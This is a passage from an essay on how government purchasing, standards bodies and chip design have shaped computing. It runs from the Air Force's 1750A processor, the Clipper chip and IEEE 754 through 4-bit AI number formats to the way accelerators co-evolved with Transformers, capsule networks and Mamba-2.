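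In June 1994 the defence secretary, William Perry, reversed the general policy. The military had 31,000 specifications and standards at the time, according to the White House's *New Ways of Doing Business*. In a Department of Defense memorandum, *Specifications & Standards* (1994), Perry told the services to state the performance they needed and, where that was impracticable, to use civilian standards. They could specify a military design only "as a last resort", and needed a waiver to do so. The Los Angeles Times' *Perry Begins Overhaul of Defense Procurement* reports his complaint that the military paid $10 or $20 for chips whose commercial versions cost a few dollars.

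MIL-STD-1750A became inactive for new designs in the summer of 1996. The memorandum does not mention it, and commercial chips had already surpassed it, so the reforms probably only hastened its retirement.

Existing software kept the standard in use much longer. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *1750A-equivalent processors upgrade F-16 displays* (1998) describes how Honeywell's engineers, who were designing new displays for the F-16, had to choose between replacing the old computer, with all the software costs, and finding an equivalent processor. The contractor TRW and the Air Force Research Laboratory built an emulator that ran old 1750A programs on a commercial PowerPC chip. Rhea relays an estimate that the emulator would save the Air Force billions of dollars. The Air Force had designed the standard to prevent dependence on one supplier, but Pyramid Semiconductor's *Microprocessors MIL-STD-1750A*,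 which still offers the chips, describes the company as their "sole source".

The Air Force set a hardware standard through its orders, and suppliers followed it for about 15 years. But the standard had little effect beyond the customers who had asked for it, because makers of office and home computers had no reason to adopt the instruction set. Even within the Air Force, it mainly changed how engineers implemented programs for navigation or weapon delivery, and there is little sign that it changed the methods those programs used.

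### The Clipper chip

In its second attempt, the government aimed at private buyers from the start. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls, and American officials feared that such products would make wiretaps useless. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects government communications, designed the chip and kept its encryption method secret.

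The chip relied on key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the key that unlocks encrypted messages. Every Clipper chip had its own key. The government split a copy of it into two parts and gave one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other to an office of the Treasury. Neither agency could decrypt a call alone, but investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both parts, reconstruct the key and listen.

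Companies did not have to use the chip, but the administration hoped that government orders would make it a standard without a law. Large orders would lower the price, and firms that wanted to speak securely with federal agencies would need compatible telephones. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption at the time, and officials offered easier export licences for products with key escrow. AT&T agreed to put the chip in its telephone device. The Justice Department's order of about 9,000 devices, at more than $1,000 each, made up the great majority of sales.

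Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union, objected that the government would have the means to listen to private calls. Cryptographers distrusted a method they could not examine. Computer companies doubted that foreign customers would buy equipment if Washington held the keys. The standards institute received about 320 comments on its draft, nearly all of them hostile. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, published details of a technical flaw in the escrow system.

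The flaw embarrassed the project, but the more basic commercial problem was that people could get encryption without escrow, including from free programs such as Pretty Good Privacy. Criminals, whose calls the government most wanted to hear, had the strongest reason to choose those alternatives. The Clipper chip was defunct by 1996.

The Air Force had been in a better position because it paid for a common instruction set and then saved on its own software. With Clipper, private customers would have paid for a feature that served investigators, and 9,000 government telephones were too few for compatibility with them to matter much. Current proposals to build reporting or location checks into AI chips face the same difficulty if they rely on voluntary purchases, since chip owners usually gain little from these functions.

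### Military orders and the integrated circuit

Early integrated circuits are better evidence of what public purchasing can do than either the Air Force processor or the Clipper chip. In the early 1960s these circuits, which put several transistors on one piece of silicon, cost too much for most commercial products. The Air Force wanted them for the guidance computer of its Minuteman II missile, and NASA wanted them for the one that would steer Apollo spacecraft to the Moon. Both were willing to pay high prices for small, light, reliable electronics.

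According to figures the economist John Tilton published in 1971, the US government bought all the integrated circuits that American companies made in 1962, directly or through its contractors, at an average price of $50. By 1968 the price had fallen to $2.33 and the government's share to 37 per cent, because commercial customers had entered the market. The early orders let manufacturers learn to mass-produce the circuits, which made them cheap enough for commercial customers.

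This history supports the claim that a government that buys early, in volume and at high prices can make a technology affordable years before private demand would have. The companies might have made integrated circuits affordable without government orders. Texas Instruments and Fairchild had developed their first integrated circuits by the end of the 1950s, before the large orders. But they would have had to find other customers willing to pay $50 for a component that did very little, and progress would probably have been slower.

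The government's orders helped to create the industry but had much less influence on which circuits became standard. To simplify testing and increase volume, Apollo's engineers built the logic of their computer almost entirely from one type of circuit, a three-input NOR gate in a style called resistor-transistor logic. This worked well for Apollo, but by the late 1960s commercial designers had moved on to faster transistor-transistor logic.

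### The public share of AI computing

The government had an advantage in 1962 because it was almost the only buyer in the market. It is now a small customer for AI accelerators, even though national laboratories still buy some of the world's fastest computers. The figures below are approximate and don't all measure the same thing, but the difference in scale is far larger than any error in them.

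| Buyer or programme | Money | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, US | $600 million | 44,500 AMD accelerators |
| JUPITER, Jülich, Germany | €500 million, including several years of operation | 24,000 NVIDIA accelerators |
| Proposed US shared research computing (NAIRR) | $2.6 billion over six years | Access for academic researchers |
| EuroHPC, European joint programme | €7 billion for 2021–27 | Supercomputers across Europe, including part of JUPITER |
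| Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | $725 billion planned for 2026 | Mostly data centres and their equipment |

The last figure comes from a count that Tom's Hardware published after the companies' first-quarter results in 2026. It equals almost $2 billion a day, enough for the four companies to spend the price of El Capitan in about seven hours and EuroHPC's seven-year budget in about four days. Their spending includes buildings and power equipment as well as chips, but much of the public computing has little to do with AI. El Capitan, for example, is mainly used to simulate nuclear weapons.

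Amazon's Trainium2 cluster for Anthropic also has about seven times as many accelerators as El Capitan and JUPITER together, although the chips differ in power.

Governments have larger plans, but these increasingly depend on private money. In 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund to support up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and expected companies to invest alongside it. The US Department of Energy announced that it would build a system of 100,000 NVIDIA GPUs at Argonne National Laboratory with NVIDIA and Oracle. A supplier that helps to finance a machine can more easily resist an unusual specification. China has gone further than the EU or the US by telling some buyers which chips to choose.

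Public buyers can still obtain features that matter to them and cost the supplier little. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, which AI developers hardly use. AMD announced the MI430X, an accelerator that keeps fast 64-bit arithmetic, for public supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and in France. It is a variant of a commercial product, and AMD did not have to change the chips it sells to AI companies.

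A specification for shared research computing could use the same approach. It could require documented instruction sets and open programming tools, so that researchers could move their work to another supplier's chips. Bidders could also have to report speeds on several AI architectures, including some that do not rely on large matrix multiplications, so that suppliers that optimise only for Transformers would lose points. The Air Force's experience suggests that such rules should cover interfaces and performance, leave circuit design to the suppliers, and be revised more often than about once a decade.

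Buying a few unusual machines might do more for neglected architectures than adding conditions to a large order. Argonne already runs a small test centre where researchers can use accelerators from companies such as Cerebras, SambaNova and Groq. A researcher with an idea that runs badly on GPUs can try it there without first persuading a manufacturer to build a chip. Buying such machines, for a few million dollars each, would weaken the hardware lottery at its earliest stage. If the idea worked, its inventors would still need a customer for thousands of the chips, and today that customer would almost certainly be a private company.

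## Number formats: from IEEE 754 to 8-bit and 4-bit AI arithmetic

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published IEEE 754, a standard for computer arithmetic, in 1985. Most microprocessor makers adopted it even though it lacked a government buyer, which the Air Force processor and the Clipper chip had depended on. Chipmakers have since tried to agree on similar standards for the much shorter numbers that AI models use.

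### How floating-point numbers work

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, a group of bits holds the exponent, which sets the number's size, and the remaining bits hold the fraction, which sets its precision. Engineers write ExMy for a format with a sign bit, x exponent bits and y fraction bits. If S, E and M are the values in the three fields, m is the number of fraction bits and the bias is a constant for the format, then the stored value is

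(−1)^S × 2^(E − bias) × (1 + M / 2^m)

If E is zero, the formula becomes (−1)^S × 2^(1 − bias) × (M / 2^m), which produces zero and a few very small values called subnormals.

In the 4-bit format E2M1, which has an exponent bias of 1, the bits 0 10 1 give a plus sign, an exponent field of 2 and a fraction field of 1, so the value is 2^(2−1) × 1.5 = 3. The format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. An extra exponent bit would extend this range, while an extra fraction bit would narrow the gaps between values.

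### Intel's draft and its rival

Computers of the 1960s and 1970s differed in the range and accuracy of their numbers, and some also had faults in their arithmetic. *IEEE 754: An Interview with William Kahan* (Severance, 1998) describes a computer on which a value could count as non-zero in addition and as zero in division. Programmers sometimes had to multiply every value by 1.0, or replace X with (X + X) − X, to make a program run reliably. Programs that had to work on several computers were often much more complicated than programs for one.

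In 1976 Intel began planning the 8087, a companion chip for its microprocessors that would do floating-point arithmetic. It hired William Kahan, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, as a consultant. Kahan first asked why Intel did not copy the arithmetic of the VAX, a computer from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). John Palmer, who was in charge of Intel's specification, expected to sell the chip in very large numbers and wanted the best arithmetic for a mass market.

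An IEEE committee on microprocessors was working on the same problem. According to *The IEEE Standard 754* (Hough, 2019), the committee's organisers wanted individual experts to agree on a standard before most products existed, because companies with products to defend would be harder to reconcile. Control Data and Cray, which made very fast computers, had no interest in microprocessors and stayed away, and IBM only observed. Kahan thought any of these three companies could have wrecked the effort.

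With Palmer's permission, Kahan and two colleagues turned Intel's specification into a draft standard. They disclosed the number formats, the special values and some of the reasoning, but not the chip's design. Intel could therefore share the standard and still keep its engineering lead.

DEC proposed its own VAX format, which many computers already used. After DEC added a version with a longer exponent, the main remaining difference was gradual underflow, the use of subnormals to fill the gap around zero. For example, without subnormals, the smallest positive value in the 4-bit format would be 1, so a chip that subtracted 1 from 1.5 would have to return 0. A program that checked that the two numbers differed before dividing by their difference would still fail.

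A DEC engineer told the committee that nobody could build fast hardware for the proposed standard. In response, Kahan's group had a student, George Taylor, present the circuit board he was designing to give a VAX the new arithmetic, and he convinced the members that such hardware was feasible. DEC then commissioned a study from G. W. Stewart, a leading specialist in numerical errors, who reported in 1981 that gradual underflow was, on balance, the right choice. By then Intel was selling the 8087, and the IBM PC, released that year, had a socket for it.

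### How far IEEE 754 reached

The final 1985 standard differed little from the draft by Kahan's group. Hough reports that most microprocessor designs adopted it in whole or in part as they gained floating-point hardware. The standard became the model for practically all floating-point hardware and software over the next 30 years, according to The Next Platform's *New Approach Could Sink Floating Point Computation*.

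The IEEE's name alone could not have secured IEEE 754's wide adoption. The institute's related 1987 standard, IEEE 854, covered decimal arithmetic and other word lengths, but Hough judges that it had little industrial impact by comparison. IEEE 754 benefited from a mass-market chip and from good timing, because many microprocessor makers had not yet built floating-point hardware and had no old format to protect. It was also narrower than the Air Force's 1750A standard. It covered only arithmetic, so manufacturers could add memory, change the instruction set or redesign the whole processor and still comply.

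The standard gave programmers more predictable results and made software easier to move between computers. DEC's format, which Kahan himself considered "really not that bad", would probably have given them much of the same benefit. The benefits also took a long time to reach programmers. Manufacturers wrote different software libraries for the parts of the standard that hardware could not handle, which again made programs harder to move. In 1998 Kahan was still complaining that programming languages lacked competent support for features that almost every chip provided.

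IEEE 754 made numerical programs more reliable, but there is little sign that it favoured one kind of program over another. Weather models and neural networks, for example, could use the same arithmetic.

### Shorter numbers for neural networks

Neural networks tolerate much less precision than scientific programs do. Hough observes that some AI fields gain more accuracy from processing extra data quickly than from calculating each result precisely.

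| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Gap just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 (IEEE 754) | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.0000001 |
| FP16 (IEEE 754) | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.001 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.008 |
| FP8, E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 |
| FP8, E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP4, E2M1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

Google developed BF16 and built it into its TPUs. The format keeps the exponent of the IEEE's 32-bit format and drops 16 bits of the fraction. The IEEE's 16-bit format is more precise but has a much smaller range, so gradients, the often tiny values that training uses to adjust a model's weights, can round to zero. Other chipmakers also adopted BF16, although it is not an IEEE format.

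With 8 bits, designers can no longer have both a wide range and reasonable precision, so engineers from NVIDIA, Arm and Intel proposed two FP8 formats in 2022. The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry body that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, made them a standard the following year.

### One scale for each block

FP4 can't represent anything between 0 and 0.5 or above 6, so it is useful only if the numbers are first scaled to fit. A single scale for a whole matrix works badly, because one unusually large value would push most of the others to zero. *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, September 2023) defined formats in which each block of 32 numbers has its own scale. Employees of AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Qualcomm wrote the specification.

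The scale takes 8 bits, all of them exponent bits, so it is always a power of two. A block in the 4-bit version, MXFP4, therefore needs

8 + 32 × 4 = 136 bits

or 4.25 bits per number. For a model with 1.6 trillion weights, the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the savings are large. The table assumes that all the weights use the same format and ignores the KV cache and other data. NVFP4 is NVIDIA's own 4-bit format.

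| Format | Bits per weight | Memory for weights | H100s needed (80 GB each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 3,200 GB | 40 |
| MXFP8 | 8.25 | 1,650 GB | 21 |
| NVFP4 | 4.5 | 900 GB | 12 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 850 GB | 11 |

The H100 has no FP4 matrix units, so software would have to convert FP4 weights to a longer format before multiplying them. Even so, when memory bandwidth limits generation speed, fetching 4.25 bits per weight instead of 16 could make generation up to 3.8 times as fast.

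The MX standard is looser than IEEE 754. A manufacturer may support any subset of the formats and may choose the internal precision and order of operations for multiplying two blocks and summing the results, so two compliant chips can give slightly different answers. This would be a serious defect in scientific computing, but a neural network that tolerates 4-bit weights can usually tolerate small differences in rounding.

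Software support has again come more slowly than the standard. The Khronos Group (2026), an industry consortium, did not approve an extension for the MX data types in SPIR-V, its intermediate language for GPU programs, until June 2026. Engineers from Arm, AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Imagination Technologies contributed to the extension.

### Rival formats

NVIDIA helped write the MX standard and then designed its own 4-bit format, NVFP4. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes two main changes from MX. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 numbers instead of 32, so an unusually large value affects fewer neighbours. Its block scale is an E4M3 number, which can take values between the powers of two. E4M3 has a narrower range than the MX scale, so NVFP4 adds a 32-bit scale for the whole matrix.

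Suppose the largest number in a block is 7. The basic MX method rounds 7 down to a power of two, 4, and divides that by the largest power of two in FP4, which is also 4. The scale is therefore 1, so the chip has to store 7 as 6. NVFP4 instead divides 7 by 6 to get a scale of about 1.17. If the matrix-wide scale is 1, the nearest E4M3 value is 1.125, and the chip recovers 6 × 1.125 = 6.75, which is much closer to 7.

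NVIDIA tested both formats by training a model with 8 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens of text. Compared with BF16, the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, was about 1.5 per cent higher with NVFP4 and about 2.5 per cent higher with MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36 per cent more tokens to match the NVFP4 model. NVIDIA has an interest in this result, but the difference is plausible given how the formats work. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips run both formats at the same rated speed, so its customers have little reason to choose MXFP4, the open standard, for training unless other chips must use the same format.

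Converting from the open format, MXFP4, to NVIDIA's NVFP4 is easier than converting back. Software can split an MXFP4 block into two NVFP4 blocks with the same scale, losing no information as long as the scales in a matrix do not vary too widely. Converting back requires rounding NVFP4's finer scales to powers of two.

Huawei has also developed its own formats, the 8-bit HiF8 and the 4-bit HiF4. HiF8 gives three fraction bits to values of moderate size and only one to very large or very small values, leaving more bits for their exponents. To win customers from NVIDIA, however, Huawei needs to run the models those customers already have, and when it announced its Ascend 950 chips in September 2025, it listed the common MXFP8 and MXFP4 formats as well as HiF8.

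The IEEE is also developing small formats for machine learning through its P3109 project. *OCP MX Scaling Formats*, a post on the blog fprox, describes P3109's 8-bit design, binary8, as a proposal. The working group was still publishing interim reports in 2025, although NVIDIA had released a chip with FP8 in 2022. The IEEE 754 committee began work before most microprocessors had floating-point hardware, but P3109 has to deal with formats that large companies already use, so it has much less room to change them.

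### Models released for a particular format

Developers have begun to release models in these formats. In August 2025 OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, after adapting them to MXFP4 in the later stages of training. Both are mixture-of-experts models that store the experts' weights, more than 90 per cent of the total, in MXFP4. The larger model has 117 billion weights and would need about 234 GB in BF16, but the released version fits on a single 80 GB GPU.

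The same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3.1 model and mentioned a format called UE8M0. In a comment under the announcement, it said the format was meant for the next generation of Chinese chips, which would appear soon. eHangzhou's *China's DeepSeek drops upgraded V3.1 model optimized for Chinese-made chips* (2025) noted that DeepSeek did not name a chip or manufacturer. Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring* reported that more than 2,800 stocks rose in the trading that followed.

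The excitement was out of proportion to the technical change. UE8M0 is the power-of-two scale from the MX standard, with a U for "unsigned". DeepSeek wrote in its model description that it used UE8M0 for compatibility with microscaling formats, and most of the companies behind those formats are American. The choice did not exclude NVIDIA, which listed V3.1 in its own model catalogue within a week and mentioned the format there (NVIDIA, 2025). In *DeepSeek nudges Chinese chipmakers on FP8 support* (2025), Trivium China interpreted the comment as a message to chipmakers and thought the markets had misunderstood it.

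That reading makes sense because a Chinese manufacturer that supported UE8M0 could count on at least one popular model to run on its chips, and DeepSeek would have more suppliers to choose from. In this case, the influence ran partly from the model developer to the hardware. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) continues the pattern by storing most of its experts in FP4, even though existing chips gain no arithmetic speed from its combination of formats.

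### What 4-bit training costs in accuracy

Training a model in 4 bits is harder than storing a finished one in 4 bits, because rounding errors can accumulate over millions of updates. FP8 training had already come close to BF16 in accuracy. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a relative accuracy loss of less than 0.25 per cent in tests on models with 16 and 230 billion weights.

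For its main 4-bit experiment, NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and compared it with the same model trained in FP8. The gap in loss stayed below 1 per cent for most of the run and grew to slightly more than 1.5 per cent near the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 per cent and the FP8 model 62.62. The 4-bit model did slightly better in mathematics but worse in programming, where it scored 56.7 compared with 59.5. NVIDIA suspects the programming gap could be due to noise in the tests.

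Only part of the model's arithmetic was 4-bit. NVIDIA kept 16 per cent of the linear layers (the large matrix multiplications that FP4 speeds up) in BF16, and kept the attention calculations in longer formats too. The engineers also had to use several techniques to control rounding errors. One was stochastic rounding, which rounds 2.25 to 2 three times out of four and to 3 the rest of the time, so that the errors cancel out on average. Without stochastic rounding of the gradients, the model trained less well.

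Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, most of them from NVIDIA, combined the best parts of several methods in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026). They trained two models on 1 trillion tokens each and left the last 15 per cent of the layers in BF16.

| Model | Gap in training loss from BF16 | Improvement on NVIDIA's 2025 method |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, dense | under 1.2 per cent | 0.24 percentage points |
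| 30 billion weights, MoE | under 0.81 per cent | 0.36 percentage points |

Training of the 8-billion-weight model broke down after 300 billion tokens when all the linear layers used 4 bits. The ranking of different methods in these experiments did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, which casts doubt on small tests of new formats. The improvements in loss were larger than the variation between repeated runs, but most differences in test scores were not.

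NVIDIA's comparison with MXFP4 suggests that even a gap of 1 per cent matters, since closing a gap of about one percentage point took 36 per cent more training text. Blackwell's matrix units run FP4 at two or three times the speed of FP8, depending on the chip, so 4-bit training could still save time overall. The saving would be smaller than the rated speeds suggest, especially because part of each model stays in longer formats. None of these studies tested the method on a model of the largest size.

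### Whether formats change architectures

Most of this evidence points to changes in implementation. DeepSeek built V3.1 from the V3 base model and kept its architecture while adopting the new scale. Developers can also change the format of a finished model. NVIDIA (2026) converted DeepSeek-V4-Flash to NVFP4 and released the result in August 2026. A model's format is therefore weak evidence of which architecture its developers would have chosen on other chips.

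The 4-bit formats do not particularly favour the Transformer either. NVIDIA's test models are hybrids that combine information from different tokens mostly through Mamba-2 layers, an alternative to attention that does not need a growing KV cache. The 12-billion-weight model has 28 Mamba-2 layers and six attention layers. The format works for both kinds of layer because both contain large matrix multiplications, which AI chips favoured long before FP4.

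Hardware can, however, prevent developers from using a better format. DeepSeek's engineers designed LogFMT, which spaces values evenly on a logarithmic scale, to compress the data that chips send each other. In tests on models with about 7 billion weights, its 8-bit version gave more accurate training than either FP8 format. But DeepSeek did not use it, because NVIDIA's chips had no circuits for it and converting values to and from LogFMT could add 50 to 100 per cent overhead to communication. This is a small example of the hardware lottery, affecting a number format rather than a kind of model.

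Formats may still influence architecture indirectly, by changing the share of time each operation takes. Suppose attention takes 20 per cent of a model's training time and linear layers take 80 per cent. If FP4 makes the linear layers four times as fast and attention stays in BF16, attention will take half of the training time. Developers would then have a stronger reason to replace some of the attention layers, as NVIDIA did in its hybrids, although the computation attention requires for long texts had already given them one.

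The effect on mixture-of-experts models is probably stronger, because 4-bit storage cuts the memory their experts occupy by almost three-quarters. OpenAI and DeepSeek applied the short formats to the experts for this reason. But Mistral released Mixtral in 2023, before NVIDIA sold any chip with FP4 matrix units, so the new formats have at most reinforced a choice developers were already making.

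## How accelerators and the Transformer developed together

Matrix multiplication became the main operation of AI without any ministry, military buyer or standards committee choosing it. Chipmakers built circuits for it because the neural networks of the 2010s relied on it. Researchers designed the Transformer to run well on parallel chips, and chipmakers then adapted later products to the Transformer. Nobody was trying to steer the field, so this history gives a baseline for how hardware affects architecture when companies and researchers follow their own interests.

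### From graphics chips to matrix units

A graphics chip (GPU) applies the same few operations to many pixels at once, much as a neural network layer does to many numbers. Hooker cites attempts to run neural networks on GPUs from as early as 2004. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto persuaded most of the field by winning an image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a network they trained on two gaming GPUs with 3 GB of memory each. The network was too large for one GPU's memory, so they changed its architecture, splitting most layers into two halves, one per GPU, that exchanged data only at certain points. Later designers kept the split layers, now called grouped convolutions, even when they had enough memory, because these layers need less arithmetic.

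Google started developing its own chip in 2013. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that the company had projected it would need twice as many data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Its engineers had the first TPU working in data centres 15 months after the project began. The chip only ran trained models, and Google still bought GPUs for training.

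The centre of the TPU is a grid of 256 by 256 cells, called a systolic array. Each cell holds one weight. Input numbers enter from the left and move one cell to the right in each clock cycle. A cell multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the product to a running total from the cell above, and passes the total down. The chip therefore reads an input from memory once and uses it 256 times, which saves much of the energy needed to move data. Each of the 65,536 cells does two calculations per cycle, and the chip runs at 700 million cycles per second, so it can perform at most 92 trillion 8-bit calculations per second.

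The Transformer did not exist when Google designed this chip. Jouppi and colleagues list what it was running in July 2016:

| Type of network | Share of TPU use | Multiply-adds per byte of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron (plain feed-forward layers) | 61% | 168–200 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 29% | 64–96 |
| Convolutional network (for images and for the game of Go) | 5% | 1,750–2,888 |

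To reach its peak speed, Google's TPU had to perform about 1,350 multiply-adds for each byte it fetched from memory. By the roofline rule, memory bandwidth limited the recurrent networks to between 5 and 7 per cent of that peak. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step of a text, but the steps run one after another, so the chip had to fetch the weights again each time. Only requests in the same batch could share a fetch, and Google could not wait for large batches because users expected quick answers. The TPU was still much faster than the processors and GPUs it replaced, but it suited convolutional networks better than the recurrent ones, which made up a larger part of its work.

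### Attention as matrix multiplication

Recurrent networks had another problem in training. Such a network keeps a state, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far, and calculates each new state from the previous one, so it cannot work on all the words at once. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave this as a main reason for dropping recurrence. Their Transformer instead computes

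Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per token, and d is the number of entries in each query. The product QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax, which uses exponentials, turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Multiplying by V then mixes the values in those proportions. In training, the chip can do this for all tokens at once.

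The drawback of attention is that its work grows with the square of the text's length, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out. Vaswani and colleagues roughly estimate that, for n tokens and a width of d, an attention layer takes n² × d operations and a recurrent layer takes n × d². For a sentence of 50 tokens and a width of 512, attention needs about a tenth of the recurrent layer's arithmetic. At 5,120 tokens, it needs ten times as much. Translation, the team's main task, involves short sentences, so the Transformer had an advantage there even before counting the benefit of parallelism.

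Hardware efficiency settled the choice between two similar ways for the Transformer to compute attention. Earlier models often used additive attention, which scores each pair of tokens with a small neural network. Its theoretical complexity is similar to that of the dot products in QKᵀ, and it gave better results when d was large. Vaswani and colleagues chose dot products because highly optimised matrix multiplication code made them much faster and let them use less memory. They then divided the dot products by √d to correct the weakness at large d.

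The Transformer team worked at Google but trained its models on eight NVIDIA P100s, GPUs without matrix units. NVIDIA had announced its first chip with matrix units, the V100, a month before the paper appeared. The V100 had 640 tensor cores, each of which multiplied two 4-by-4 matrices and added the result to a third in every cycle. Together they reached 125 trillion calculations per second, about eight times the rate of the chip's ordinary 32-bit circuits. *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019) describes the method as systolic, like the TPU's, although NVIDIA's version does not keep one matrix fixed in the cells. The first matrix units and the Transformer were thus separate responses to the fact that parallel matrix multiplication was the most efficient way to do a lot of arithmetic.

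Chipmakers only later began to design for the Transformer by name. In 2022 NVIDIA gave the H100 a "Transformer Engine", which switches layers between 8-bit and 16-bit numbers during training. The softmax exponentials then became a bottleneck, because the matrix units do not calculate them. With 128 numbers per query, attention needs 512 matrix calculations and one exponential for each pair of tokens. The H100 can do about 989 trillion matrix calculations per second but only about 3.9 trillion exponentials, so the exponentials take half as long as the matrix work. The next generation, Blackwell, more than doubled the matrix speed but barely changed the speed of exponentials, so the two took about equal time. In Blackwell Ultra, the 2025 revision, NVIDIA doubled the speed of exponentials, a change that few other workloads would have justified.

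### Capsule networks

The capsule network, Hooker's example of a possible loser, is poorly matched to GPUs. A capsule is a group of artificial neurons that represents one part of an object and its position. To make a prediction about each larger object it might belong to, a capsule multiplies its output by a separate small matrix. A routing procedure then repeatedly gives more weight to the predictions that agree. The GPU therefore has to perform many small matrix multiplications instead of a few large ones.

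Paul Barham and Michael Isard ran into this problem in their research at Google. They report in *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut* (2019) that their best solution in the two main programming frameworks was to build each operation from existing ones, which meant copying and rearranging about 100 times as much data as necessary. A tool that generates GPU code automatically produced a faster version than their hand-written one, but it took around 17 minutes for a single operation, and a full model has many.

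Barham and Isard blame the software as well as the chips. Accelerators are so hard to program that engineers concentrate on optimising a few large kernels, the programs that carry out single operations. Researchers get most of the chip's speed if their ideas use those kernels, but may get very little if they need a new one. Engineers can still write new kernels. Nair and Jiang (2018), in a Princeton student project called *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, used generated code to train capsule networks 2.2 times as fast, and other engineers achieved a fourfold gain by grouping the small multiplications.

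Capsule networks themselves also proved weaker than their supporters had hoped, even at recognising distorted images, their supposed strength. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) trained several networks on normal handwritten digits until each scored about 99.2 per cent, then tested them on rotated, stretched or shifted digits.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Accuracy on distorted digits |
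|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network used in the original comparison | 35.4 | 66% |
| Capsule network | 13.5 | 79% |
| Convolutional network that averages over the whole image | 5.3 | 94% |

The original comparison had used a weak baseline. In a separate experiment, Gu and colleagues removed the routing procedure, the part that most distinguishes the design, from a simplified capsule network, and accuracy rose from about 90 to 93.5 per cent. Images of digits this small need little computation, so slow hardware cannot explain the result. Capsule networks might still do better on larger images, and slow kernels made that harder to test. But they are no longer a convincing example of a superior idea that hardware suppressed.

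### Mamba and Mamba-2

Mamba is a better test because its inventors published versions before and after they adapted it to the hardware. It is a state-space model, a modern relative of the recurrent network. Instead of a growing KV cache, it keeps a state of fixed size:

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

y_t = C_tᵀ h_t

Here x_t is the input for the current token, h_t the state and y_t the output. A_t determines how much of the old state is kept, B_t how the new input is added to it, and C_t how the output is computed from the state. In Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, all three depend on the current input, so the model can keep some information and discard the rest. The update is simple enough that a chip can process many steps at once with a method called a parallel scan. But the scan runs on the general-purpose circuits and leaves the much faster matrix units idle.

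Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, made two changes for Mamba-2. In the original, each number in the state had its own decay rate. In Mamba-2 they all share one rate, a_t. The original also treated every input channel separately, while Mamba-2 handles them in groups of 64 or 128, the usual sizes of attention heads. With these restrictions the whole layer becomes y = Mx, where M is a matrix with the entries

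M_ji = (a_j × a_{j−1} × … × a_{i+1}) × (C_jᵀ B_i) for i ≤ j

and zeros elsewhere. The second factor compares two tokens much as a query and a key do in attention, and the first reduces the influence of tokens further back. Computing all of M would bring back the quadratic cost of attention, so Mamba-2 divides the text into chunks. *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes this as splitting the matrix into diagonal and off-diagonal blocks.

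For example, suppose the state is a single number, a is always 0.5, B and C are 1, and the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Computed one at a time, the states are 1, 2.5, 4.25 and 6.125. Mamba-2 could instead split the inputs into two chunks of two and process both chunks at the same time, getting 1 and 2.5 for the first and 3 and 5.5 for the second. It then carries the first chunk's final state, 2.5, into the second chunk, halving it once for the third input and twice for the fourth. Adding the resulting 1.25 and 0.625 to the second chunk's states gives 4.25 and 6.125, the same as before. In a real model, the work inside each chunk consists of matrix multiplications. With chunks of 256 tokens, a text of 4,096 tokens leaves only 16 chunk states to link in order.

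The new layer ran two to eight times as fast as Mamba's optimised scan and allowed a state eight times as large with little slowdown. It matched FlashAttention-2's speed at about 2,000 tokens and was six times as fast at 16,000. Dao had also written FlashAttention-2, so the comparison was not against neglected code.

Dao and Gu acknowledge that the restrictions slightly reduce what the layer can express. They accepted this to gain speed on matrix units, and the single decay rate would have offered much less benefit on a chip without such units. This is unusually clear evidence that hardware changed an architecture rather than just its code. The loss in quality seems to have been small, partly because the larger state compensated. In their tests, a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion weights did better than the original Mamba at a similar size and better than a 6.9-billion-weight version of Pythia,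 an open Transformer trained on the same dataset. These models are small by current standards.

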